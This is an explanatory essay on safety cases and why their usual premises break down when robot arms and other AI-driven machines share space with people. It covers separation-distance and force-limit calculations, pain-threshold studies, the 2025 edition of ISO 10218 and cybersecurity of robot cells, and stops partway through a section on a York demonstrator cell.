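# Safety assurance when people and AI systems share a space: the problems that arise and why standard safety cases struggle with them

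## What a safety case is and what it holds fixed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs a hazardous system writes one, and a regulator or independent assessor examines it, usually before the system goes into service. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do defence suppliers and carmakers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its wording of the definition from Defence Standard 00-56, which Britain's defence ministry applies to the equipment it buys.

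Engineers now need the same kind of argument for machines that work among people and use AI to perceive their surroundings and choose what to do, such as robot arms on open factory floors, walking robots and driverless cars. In these shared spaces, people and machines act at the same time with no barrier between them. People do unexpected things, work passes back and forth between person and machine, and after an accident it is often unclear who had the duty to prevent it. Older automatic systems mostly avoided these problems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's automated Docklands Light Railway, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic. A collaborative robot in a factory or a car on a public road has no such controls.

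A safety case differs from a certificate or a stack of test reports because its conclusion is about an outcome, namely that "the system is safe enough". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from "the design follows the standard", which is about a product, and "we ran the best available tests", which is about a process. Neither statement amounts to the safety conclusion, so whoever writes the case has to explain why the design and the tests justify it. They also bear the burden of proof, since the reader should treat the system as unsafe until convinced by the argument.

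### From Windscale to other industries

In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and burned for several hours. The fire led Parliament to pass the first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The new inspectors had no authority over Windscale, because the Act left out the Atomic Energy Authority's sites, and they spent the 1960s on the first civil power reactors. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* then consolidated the earlier legislation. Under section 4, the minister attaches to each site licence whatever conditions seem necessary or desirable for safety. The safety case entered the law through these conditions. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that one of the standard conditions requires the operator to produce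 and maintain an adequate safety case.

Habli and colleagues date the first adoption of safety cases to 1965, but a single date slightly oversimplifies the history. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a history of research in the field, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s.

The new approach moved the job of working out precautions from the regulator to the company. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator specifies the precaution. Wilkinson, an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, quotes British regulations of 1965 under which nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the means open. His example is the Factories Act 1961, which says "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely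 fenced". The factory owner must work out which parts are dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case regime goes further. The operator identifies the hazards (a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm), sets out how it will control them, and defends the analysis before a regulator who can forbid the activity. Once the regulator accepts the case, running the plant in any other way is an offence.

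Writing the argument down can be useful in itself. Wilkinson describes an offshore platform from the 1970s whose operator, while preparing its safety case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent about £6 million fixing this.

Safety cases spread from one industry to another partly because of accidents. In 1974, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people after a badly executed change to the process. The chemical release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 was followed by a European directive and, in 1984, by British regulations that required chemical manufacturers to write safety reports. The offshore industry adopted safety cases late, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. Railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell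 Tower fire of 2017. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries and found that it also spread because industries were breaking up into more organisations and adopting new technology faster than regulators could write detailed rules for it. The defence ministry made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996, and an international standard, ISO 26262, led carmakers to adopt them. Most recently, AI researchers, governments and developers have taken up the idea for general-purpose models.

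### Goals, evidence and things taken as given

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, expects a safety case to link claims to evidence through arguments. *Safety cases* (2026), ONR's guide for its inspectors, gives the example of a claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence can include calculations, test results, operating experience and data on human performance. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

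ONR leaves the format to the operator. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of safety engineers, maintains its definition. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has six core elements:

| Element | Shape | What the author puts in it |
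|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the sub-claims add up to the claim above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Its own box, beside the argument | Information that limits the scope of a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsubstantiated on purpose |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

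Two kinds of arrow join them. An arrow with a solid head links an element to another that supports it, and one with a hollow head links an element to its context, assumptions or justification. When two sub-goals support a goal, the author is claiming that if both sub-goals are true, the goal is too. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

Context and assumptions need more attention than they usually get. A context attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath that goal, and nothing lower down may contradict it. An assumption, drawn as an oval, must be valid for the claim above it to be valid, yet by definition the author offers no support for it. The standard gives the example of a strategy that argues for safety by eliminating every hazard, which rests on the large assumption that somebody has identified all the credible ones. SCSC acknowledges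 that drawing an argument does not make it true. The diagram only makes it easier for a reader to see where to challenge the argument.

### A robot behind a fence

Suppose a robot arm stacks boxes in a factory, inside a fence with one gate. The gate has an interlock, a switch that cuts power to the arm whenever the gate opens. A small safety case for this setup might run as follows.

- **Top claim:** the robot strikes no worker.
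- **Context:** one arm, stacking boxes, inside a closed fence with a single gate.
- **Strategy:** show that a person and a moving robot are never in the cell together.
- **Empty-cell claim:** nobody is inside the fence while the robot moves. Evidence: measurements of the fence's height and gaps, and a survey of the ways in.
- **Interlock claim:** opening the gate stops the arm before anyone can reach it. Evidence: stopping-time tests and failure data for the switch.
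- **Maintenance claim:** technicians who have to go inside follow a procedure, locking the power off and keeping the key. Evidence: the written procedure, training records and spot checks.
- **Assumptions:** nobody climbs the fence or tapes the gate switch down.

Each sub-claim covers a different situation. The fence keeps out people who have no reason to be inside, and the interlock stops the arm when anyone opens the gate. The maintenance procedure is needed because a colleague could shut the gate behind a technician and restart the arm, which the interlock would not prevent.

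The argument is strong because its author needs to know very little about the arm or the people near it. The arm can hit someone only if it is moving while a person is within reach, and the fence prevents that. The argument therefore holds even if the arm swings at full speed, its software has the wrong locations for the boxes, and the people outside are tired, new to the job or looking at their phones.

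The evidence is easy to gather as well. Suppose the gate is two metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, and a worker in a hurry covers that distance in one second. If tests show that the arm stops 0.4 seconds after the gate opens, the margin is 0.6 seconds. The building's layout fixes the distance, so the margin stays the same on other days and shifts, and with other workers of the same speed, until the brakes wear.

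### The same robot without the fence

If the factory removes the fence but leaves the arm, the boxes and the software unchanged, the top claim can keep its wording, since the factory still wants no worker struck. But the context is now wrong because it describes a closed fence, and in GSN a context applies to everything below it.

When a factory removes the fence so that people can work near the moving arm, the empty-cell claim becomes false, not just unsupported. Without a line on the floor to mark the cell, "inside" also means very little. The safety case then needs a new strategy that allows for a person and a moving robot in the same place, and argues either that they will not touch or that contact will not injure the person.

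The interlock claim no longer applies because there is no gate, and the test results for the gate switch are irrelevant. A scanner or camera has to detect the worker instead, which is much harder than detecting whether a gate is open, because the worker may be crouching, half hidden by a pallet, or wearing overalls the colour of the floor. If the detection relies on machine learning, as McDermid and colleagues point out, the developers trained the system on examples without ever defining its objective directly, and it will meet situations that were not among those examples. The safety case also can't assume that the worker is two metres from the arm at the moment of detection, since the distance now depends on where the worker is standing.

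The maintenance claim is weakened least. A technician can still lock off the power before a repair, and the procedure is as good as it was. But the claim no longer covers small jobs. A worker who frees a jammed box or wipes a dirty lens is doing maintenance beside a live machine, and with no gate to open, nothing marks when the procedure begins. The training records of three technicians also don't show that the cleaner can do this work safely.

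The old assumptions were modest. "Nobody climbs the fence" rules out only a rare and deliberate act. The assumption that replaces it has to be something like "people near the arm will move in ways the sensors and the brakes can cope with", and it has to hold for everybody, all day.

### Four premises the fence had settled

The safety case for the fenced robot needed no argument about who was present and how they behaved, where the system ended, who did which task, or who was responsible for each duty, because the fence had fixed all of these.

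With a fence in place, a safety case could assume that nobody was inside it and that the conduct of people outside made no difference. Without the fence, it has to describe everyone who might come near, including people who were not invited. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that brought six British regulatory and assurance bodies to Manchester in September 2024. Participants who worked through the case of a robot inspecting railway lines raised the problem of trespassers, whom they thought human-operated systems could often manage better.

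The system boundary separates what a safety case covers from what it assumes. For the stacking robot, the boundary was steel mesh, and the author could leave out the lighting, the forklift routes and the staffing rota because none of them could bring a person into contact with the arm. On an open floor, any of them can. The boundary also depends far more on the place than on the machine. McDermid and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that assists residents in a retirement home and is physically identical to one in a factory. The hazards and precautions differ, so a safety case written for the factory would not cover the retirement home. The Manchester participants saw the same difficulty when an owner gives a robot a job outside its original safety limits.

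Task allocation, the division of work between people and machines, was also stable. The arm stacked, workers handled boxes on their own side of the mesh, and technicians made repairs with the power off. When people and robots work together, a worker may steady a leaning stack or take over an awkward box, and each such change creates a combination of person, motion and load that the hazard analysis may not have included. People also do work that nobody has specified. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, a person asked to drive from York to London fills in countless unstated details. If a machine does the driving, its developers become responsible for those details, including any they haven't noticed. Abeywickrama and colleagues list the changing role of people in more automated systems as a challenge for assurance, along with deciding how much automation and training each function needs.

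A safety case also holds role responsibilities fixed, meaning the duties that a person or organisation has because of the position it holds. In the fenced cell these are easy to list: the manufacturer is responsible for the arm's stopping performance, the installer for the fence and the interlock, and the employer for the maintenance procedure and the training. Nuclear practice is stricter. ONR places the legal responsibility for an adequate safety case on the dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, regardless of who within it looks after the documents. That works because one organisation controls the site and decides who comes in. No one has that control over a street, and on a shared factory floor a collision may involve the arm's maker, the supplier of its perception software, the employer and the worker who stepped forward. The Manchester workshop counted accountability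 and liability for the failures of autonomous systems among the problems still to solve.

### What the definition asks for and what practice supplies

The definition of a safety case does not require these premises to stay fixed or unstated. ONR expects every case to state its boundaries, its assumptions and any limits on its validity. It also expects the people who operate and maintain the plant to help write the case, and the owner to maintain it actively through every stage of the plant's life. GSN has a separate symbol for assumptions so that readers can see them. In the industries that Sujan and colleagues reviewed, regulators and operators treat the case as a document that needs continuous updating. The method that McDermid and colleagues propose for autonomous systems also includes a step for what happens when the machine operates outside the conditions its designers intended. An author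 could therefore write an orthodox safety case for a shared space that fully sets out the uncertainty about people and the changes in their tasks.

Practice has often fallen short of this, and critics complain that there is little firm evidence of how well safety cases work. The notorious example of poor practice is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people aboard. A later review, which ONR summarises for its inspectors, found that operators at the aircraft's base did not know its original safety case existed, and full access to it was possible only from one computer terminal at the contractor's offices. The problem persists, and ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance as part of an effort to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to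 run their plants safely.

This is partly carelessness, but there are also sensible reasons to settle a safety argument early and leave it alone. In the early 1970s the nuclear inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national utility a great deal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the utility's fear of more late demands led to the pre-construction safety report. Pressure to revisit safety arguments came around 1980, when operators planned to run their oldest reactors well past their expected life of 20 to 25 years, and the industry developed the periodic safety review to deal with ageing. ONR still expects a review at least every ten years, with a change-control process for modifications in between. That schedule suits slow changes such as corrosion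 and valve wear, but on a floor shared by people and AI systems the relevant facts can change when somebody moves a pallet.

Engineers also know how to collect evidence about the machine better than about the people near it. Habli and colleagues observe that handing tasks from people to AI challenges established engineering standards because those standards centre on a high degree of control over systems and their environments. A stopping-time test is cheap, and its result remains valid as long as the arm and its brakes don't change. No comparable test exists for the next visitor who walks past the arm. The notation allows an author to declare "visitors keep their distance" as an assumption without any evidence that they will.

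## A worker and a robot arm sharing a workspace

When a factory removes the fence around a robot arm, engineers have to replace assumptions such as "visitors keep their distance" with conditions they can calculate and test. There are two main ways to do this. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the person and the arm, and the arm slows or stops early enough that no moving part touches anyone. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch a person, but it moves slowly enough and its surfaces are blunt enough that the contact should not injure them. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out both methods in 2016. It also covers two simpler arrangements. In one, the arm stands still whenever someone is in the shared area, and in the other, it moves only when a worker guides it by hand.

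The designer needs to know different things about people for each method. Stopping the arm in time requires knowing where people are and how fast they can get closer. Limiting force requires knowing which part of the body the arm might hit, with what surface, and how much force that part can take.

### Stopping before contact

Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which a robot can still stop before a person reaches it. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 as a sum of six distances:

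**Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr**

Suppose an arm is moving at 1.0 m/s. Its control system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and its brakes then need 0.3 seconds to stop it. The arm travels 0.15 m while braking.

| Term | What it covers | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 1.00 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
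| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Zr | Error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| **Sp** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.05 m** | **1.41 m** |

The largest term is the person's speed multiplied by the full 0.4 seconds, so every extra 0.1 m/s of human speed adds 4 cm to the distance. The default for walking is 1.6 m/s, which applies when the system doesn't monitor how fast the person is moving, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer et al., 2021). That speed is 5.8 km/h, a brisk walk, while 2.5 m/s is 9 km/h, a jog.

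Suppose a worker jogs towards a robot arm that starts to react only when they are 1.05 m away. If the sensors are exactly right and the arm slows at a constant rate, the gap has shrunk to 0.70 m when braking starts. The worker and the arm collide a little over 0.2 seconds later, with the arm still moving at about 0.25 m/s. Most of the impact comes from the worker's own speed, and they would have hit a stationary arm almost as hard. But the collision makes the safety case's claim that no moving part would touch anyone false, even though the sensor, the controller and the brakes all met their specifications.

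The allowances for sensing (C, Zd and Zr) add up to 0.16 m. If none of them were needed, the 1.05 m would be enough for a person moving at 2.0 m/s, but a designer can't count on this because a fast approach may coincide with a poor measurement.

A lunge creates a different problem, because the worker's feet may not move. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the person as a single rigid body and relies on the allowance C to cover the reach of an arm. Svarny and colleagues instead used a depth camera and image-recognition software to locate points on the worker's upper body, such as the nose, elbows and wrists. They drew a sphere around each point, large enough to enclose the nearby parts of the body, so that a fingertip counted as well as a wrist. This handles an outstretched hand much better, but it still assumes that the hand moves at 1.6 m/s. The setup also ignored the worker's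 legs and assumed "standard behavior of the operator", which excludes somebody who trips over a cable and falls towards the robot.

A robot can also adjust its speed continuously as the gap changes. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, rearrange the formula to give the highest speed at which the arm may approach a person at a given distance. With the numbers from the example, an arm 0.60 m from a walking person may approach at about 0.43 m/s, and at 0.32 m it must have stopped. To allow for joggers without increasing the distance beyond 1.05 m, the arm has to slow from 1.0 to about 0.67 m/s. Protecting faster people therefore requires more floor space or more production time, which gives factories a reason to prefer the lower figure for human speed.

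The required separation distance varies a great deal between real installations. Svarny and colleagues calculated 1.17 m for a KUKA arm moving at 1 m/s that took 0.43 seconds to stop, including 0.85 m for the person's movement. Escaida Navarro and colleagues calculated only 0.236 m for a different arm, the UR10e, before adding C and Zd. They assume that the arm moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds, and stops in 100 milliseconds over a distance of 0.05 m. But an arm that braked evenly from that speed over 100 milliseconds would travel 0.25 m, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m. Their figure therefore suits an arm moving well below its top speed.

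### Where the walking speed comes from

The robot's terms in the formula come from tests on the robot. Svarny and colleagues measured their software's calculation times and recorded the arm's top speed, but they took the person's speed from ISO/TS 15066. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes more mathematical methods, which compute every position a person could reach in the next fraction of a second and let the robot move only if it can stop outside all of them. Such a method can prove that a moving robot will not touch a person, whichever direction the person moves. But the proof also depends on an assumed maximum speed for each body part, for which the paper's example is again 1.6 m/s, and it does not cover someone who moves faster.

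By contrast, Faroni and colleagues, who planned the robot's path in advance, wrote that planners can hardly predict the velocity of a person's body with low uncertainty, and they set it to zero in their experiments. This simplification is sensible for estimating how long a job will take, but it would be dangerous in a safety case because zero is the most favourable value to assume for a person who might approach the robot.

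The 1.6 m/s figure is a useful convention because it lets two engineers get the same answer. But the safety case makes a claim about one particular floor, so its evidence would have to come from watching people there. Their average speed would be of little use, because the assumption fails whenever someone approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. Suppose that one approach in a thousand is that fast, and that workers approach the arm 200 times a shift. The assumption would then fail about once every five shifts, although in most cases the arm would be far enough away, or moving in another direction, and nobody would be hurt. It would also help to measure hands and torsos separately, and to observe people when a box jams or a shift is about to end, because they are most likely to hurry then.

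The safety argument also assumes that the camera locates the person correctly. Svarny and colleagues point out that their depth camera had no safety rating, and that the system can misjudge where the person is when the robot blocks the camera's view. To avoid detecting people who were not there, they discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.6. They chose that threshold using a scene with nobody in it, so they could measure false detections but not how often the software misses a person, which is the rate the safety argument needs.

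### Limiting the force of a contact

Force limiting avoids the question of how quickly the worker arrives by letting the contact happen. In practice, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains, integrators typically set the arm to one constant speed that would be acceptable in the worst collision possible at that workplace. (An integrator is the company that combines a robot with its tool and surroundings into a working installation.)

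ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the arm strikes a body part that can recoil. In a quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against an object such as a table and keeps pressing. For both, the limit is the onset of pain, and the specification does not allow even slight injuries. It lists limits for 29 places on the body.

To turn a limit into a speed, the engineer treats the body as a spring. All the energy of the moving mass goes into compressing the tissue, and the peak force must stay below the permitted pressure multiplied by the area of contact. This gives:

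**v = p × A / √(μ × k)**

Here p is the permitted pressure, A the contact area, k the stiffness of the body part, and μ the effective mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part. Svarny and colleagues calculated the speed limit for a blow to the chest. They counted half the robot's 23.9 kg as moving mass, as the specification allows, and 40 kg for the person, which gives a μ of 9.2 kg. With a pressure limit of 240 N/cm², a contact area of 1 cm² and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the top speed is 0.50 m/s. They ran the arm at 0.42 m/s to leave a safety margin.

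That margin is smaller than it seems. If someone fits a tool with three-quarters of the contact area, the permitted speed falls to about 0.38 m/s, and the arm is too fast even though its program hasn't changed. The mass is also uncertain. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues, who found that counting half the robot's mass is wrong. The engineer should use the reflected mass, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact and changes with the arm's posture and direction. In the chest example, a moving mass of 23.9 kg instead of half that would lower the limit to 0.39 m/s.

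The standard's simpler reduced-speed mode has the same weakness. It counts contact at less than 0.25 m/s as safe, but Thumm and colleagues report that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. They also cite tests showing that stopping a robot once it detects a collision does little to reduce the first peak of force, because the robot reacts too late. Stopping on contact mainly helps a person who would otherwise stay trapped.

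Svarny and colleagues combined the two protections. Their best arrangement let the arm run at full speed until any tracked part of the worker came close, then slowed it to 0.42 m/s. It stopped the arm only when the worker's head came within 0.60 m, because ISO/TS 15066 allows no contact between a moving robot and a person's head. In a mock task repeated 20 times, in which the worker reached in to replace an object, this arrangement finished faster than any other collaborative setup they tried. However, combining the protections makes the safety argument depend on both sets of assumptions, because the force limit is valid only if the camera can tell a head from an elbow.

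### The pain data behind the limits

The specification's pressure limits come from a study by Melia and colleagues, who tested pain by pressing a small metal block against 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body. The force limits for blunt contact have weaker support. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that these limits came from a literature survey and remain preliminary.

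Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements on 112 people at 28 body locations. To imitate trapping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block into the volunteer at 1 mm per second, and the volunteer pressed a switch to release it at the first slight pain. To imitate a blow, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, 0.05 m/s faster each time (0.01 m/s on the head), until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up before the impact. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions, and the researchers built a statistical model that designers can use to calculate a limit for a mixed workforce and a chosen percentile. They left out the neck muscle because doctors feared that a blow there could damage nerves that control essential functions. This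 omission is reasonable, but a safety case should be especially careful about that part of the body.

Other studies suggest that people differ widely in how much force causes them pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests of 40 men on 29 body parts. The average force at which pain began ranged from 23.7 N at the most sensitive place to 106.9 N at the least sensitive. The standard deviations there were 16.7 N and 66.4 N, well over half of the averages, so a force that one man barely noticed would clearly hurt another. The average force that caused the most pain the men could bear was roughly four times higher, ranging from 90.4 to 429.7 N. This gives some reassurance that a limit near the onset of pain leaves a margin before the pain becomes unbearable.

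The shape of the robot also matters. In 148 trials, Han, Park and colleagues struck 37 men on the upper arm and thigh with a metal cylinder and a metal wedge with a rounded edge (*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, 2024). The wedge typically caused pain at a lower force, and they concluded that a single limit per body part may not be enough for robots of different shapes. They saw reddened skin in two cases, both from the wedge on the thigh, and no bruises.

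Whether avoiding pain also avoids injury depends on the type of contact. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 body sites for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, and assumed that pain begins before mild injury. Behrens and colleagues confirmed this in their first tests on arms and legs. But Thumm and colleagues cite a laboratory study of clamping with sharp or edged objects in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage. In a follow-up study, serious skin injuries began only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move away. Pushing a table closer to a robot may therefore make a previously harmless arm and tool dangerous, because the arm could clamp someone against the table.

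The samples are also a poor match for many workforces. Han and colleagues recruited only men aged 19 to 32, because few women applied, and excluded people with conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma. Factories employ many people who are over 32 or have these conditions.

Setting a force limit also means choosing a percentile of the measured pain thresholds. Han and colleagues used the third quartile as their candidate limit, so about three-quarters of their volunteers felt pain at or below that force. A worker whose employer promises that contact will not hurt would probably expect a limit below which most people feel no pain. The choice of percentile may be defensible, since slight pain is not an injury, but the safety case should state it and explain why it is acceptable for the people on that floor.

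### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators. The 2011 edition named the methods of collaboration but gave little detail, which ISO/TS 15066 supplied in 2016. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reported that many manufacturers thought the guidance did not go far enough, and that companies were going back to barriers or to having people and robots use the space at different times.

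ISO published a new edition of its industrial robot safety standard in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the old edition chapter by chapter. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether a robot is safe to work beside depends on more than the robot itself. A light, rounded arm may be safe when it hands over foam blocks but dangerous when it holds a knife. The standard now defines a collaborative application, which includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the program and any supporting machines, and the integrator must assess them together. The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06, makes the same change, which a robotics engineer interviewed by Manufacturing Dive called an "overdue correction".

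*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three designs for fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage: a fenced robot, a robot with fixed sensors that keep it apart from people, and an autonomous robot whose safety zone moves with it. Each design needs its own risk assessment even though the job is the same, so certifying the arm once would not be enough to show that any of them is safe.

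The new edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066. The separation formula is now in a binding annex, while the force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, which gives guidance. The main text refers to the informative annex, however, and integrators must now measure the forces and pressures of a contact. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the limits have not changed, so the figures Behrens and colleagues called preliminary in 2022 are now part of the main standard, and assessors will give them more weight when reviewing a design.

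This edition usefully widens the system boundary. Under the old approach, an author could describe the arm and treat the table, the gripper and the workpiece as surroundings. Now the assessment includes the table, which might trap a hand. But ISO (2025) still excludes applications to which the public or non-working adults have access, and the hazards of mobility when a robot rides on a mobile platform. A school party visiting the factory would therefore take the cell outside the standard, even if the children stood where a worker normally stands.

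The integrator still has to know the job before the robot starts. The risk assessment must consider the characteristics of the application and the cell, including a list of tasks that has grown from 10 to 22. The old list dealt mainly with operation, setting and maintenance. The new one is a clear improvement because it covers the whole life of the installation, including commissioning, software integration, changes to the application and disposal. For separation monitoring, the instruction handbook must state the number of people and the stopping distances. But all of this describes work that somebody has already planned. The standard covers misuse only if it is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator", and the integrator may not foresee how the workers will divide the job months after the cell is installed.

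A robot that chooses its own movements makes this harder. Thumm and colleagues object that earlier safety methods assume the robot follows a path known in advance, which an autonomous robot does not have. The 2025 edition doesn't forbid such a robot. It provides for software limits on where the arm may go and how fast, and for limits that change with operating conditions, so an integrator could argue that every movement within those limits is safe. That argument is sound for the arm's speed and reach but weaker for consequences that depend on the task. An arm that stays within its limits can still pick up the wrong object and carry it sharp end first, when the force calculation used the contact area of the intended object.

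Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements and paperwork to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, and perhaps to discourage human-robot collaboration where a factory doesn't need it. This may not be bad for safety, because if a job works equally well with the robot behind a fence, it is still easier to argue that the fenced setup is safe.

### Security as part of the safety argument

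The 2011 edition had no requirements on cybersecurity. The 2025 edition requires a cyber threat assessment and measures against unauthorised access to the controls. It also requires protection for the settings of safety functions, including checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, and it no longer matches if someone changes them.

The worked example shows why these belong in a safety standard. The 1.05 m separation distance is correct only while the arm's speed limit is 1.0 m/s. If someone raises the limit to 1.5 m/s without changing the separation distance, the arm needs 0.45 seconds to stop with the same braking force, and the correct distance becomes 1.53 m. If the settings stay the same but someone interferes with the network so that the sensor's readings reach the controller 0.2 seconds late, the correct distance becomes 1.57 m. In both cases the arm will begin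 to stop when the person is about half a metre too close, even though the scanner, the controller and the brakes will all pass their tests.

Safety engineers are used to reasoning about parts that wear out or break. The new standard requires the safety functions of all but the smallest, slowest robots to reach a set level of reliability (performance level d or SIL 2), and the evidence includes how often components fail. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack this way. Safety and security engineers can also mean different things by "risk". Gleirscher and colleagues note that safety engineers traditionally calculate it as likelihood multiplied by severity, whereas security engineers also consider who might want to attack, what access they have, and losses such as stolen designs or a damaged reputation.

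One example is a spot-welding cell with an open side, where a worker and a robot exchange parts through a shared hand-over area. If the worker enters the cell during welding, the welding machine must switch off and the robot must change to speed and separation monitoring. If the worker comes close to the welding spot, the robot must stop. Both requirements depend on the same signal for the worker's position. Anyone who can replace that signal with "nobody present" can disable both protections, even though the safety analysis treated them as responses to separate hazards.

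Gleirscher and colleagues also reproduce a list from the security company Trend Micro of attacks on industrial robots. It links injuries to operators with attacks that change the robot's state and attacks that change the state the operator believes it is in. The second kind would endanger even a careful worker who checks the screen before reaching in, and it requires no change to the arm's movements.

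Checksums help with altered settings but not with false sensor readings. For those, the 2025 edition sets requirements for safe communication, including countermeasures against corrupted and delayed messages. People are another weakness. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that most systems check a user's identity only at the start of a session, so if a technician walks away from a terminal, the next person has the same privileges. They were investigating continuous checks, such as recognising a worker by the forces they apply when pushing the robot. This might close the gap, but it would also mean constantly monitoring workers, and the researchers say the employer might need the workers' informed consent for that.

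A safety case could deal with security by assuming that the system is secure. The technical report IEC TR 63069 recommends drawing a security perimeter and carrying out the safety analysis inside it. Like the fence around the old robot, the perimeter lets the analyst ignore threats as long as it keeps them out. However, it is much harder to inspect than steel mesh, and it can fail without anyone visiting the factory. If a researcher publishes a flaw in the controller's software, a well-supported safety claim can lose much of its support within a day.

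Gleirscher and colleagues favour letting the safety and security teams work separately but exchange information and settle conflicts at agreed points. An access rule that keeps intruders out, for example, may also block data that a safety function needs, and shutting down a compromised system in the middle of a task may be more dangerous than letting it finish. Software updates are the most common source of conflict. When a supplier issues a patch for a security flaw, the factory can install it and run software that differs from the version that was safety-tested, or wait and run software with a flaw that attackers know about. The supplier may provide the patch only as a compiled program, so the integrator cannot read what has changed. Repeating the stopping-time tests would show whether the arm still brakes in 0.3 seconds, but the factory also has to decide whether people may work beside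 it until those tests are finished.

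## Work passed between people and robots in a factory cell and a clinic

A worker and a robot arm can swap tasks in ways that nobody analysed, even if the arm always keeps the correct separation distance. The safety case then describes the wrong division of work and may omit some hazards.

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines by general rules. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed people as better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at repeating routine tasks and applying force smoothly. In 1978 a naval research report on undersea robot arms introduced levels of automation, a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In *Teaming with industrial cobots*, Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues review both approaches and critics' objection that giving a task to a machine also changes the work left for people. They found no agreed method for assigning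 tasks to collaborative robots, and companies often decide case by case. Most of these robots still performed fairly fixed actions, so one planned sequence described the job reasonably well.

### The RECOLL cell

RECOLL, a demonstrator project in the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, had a worker and a robot share a sequence of tasks in a manufacturing cell. A task model set out the actions the designers expected, and the system tracked points of interest in the cell to check that events matched the model. If something unexpected happened, the robot went into an error state and stopped moving.

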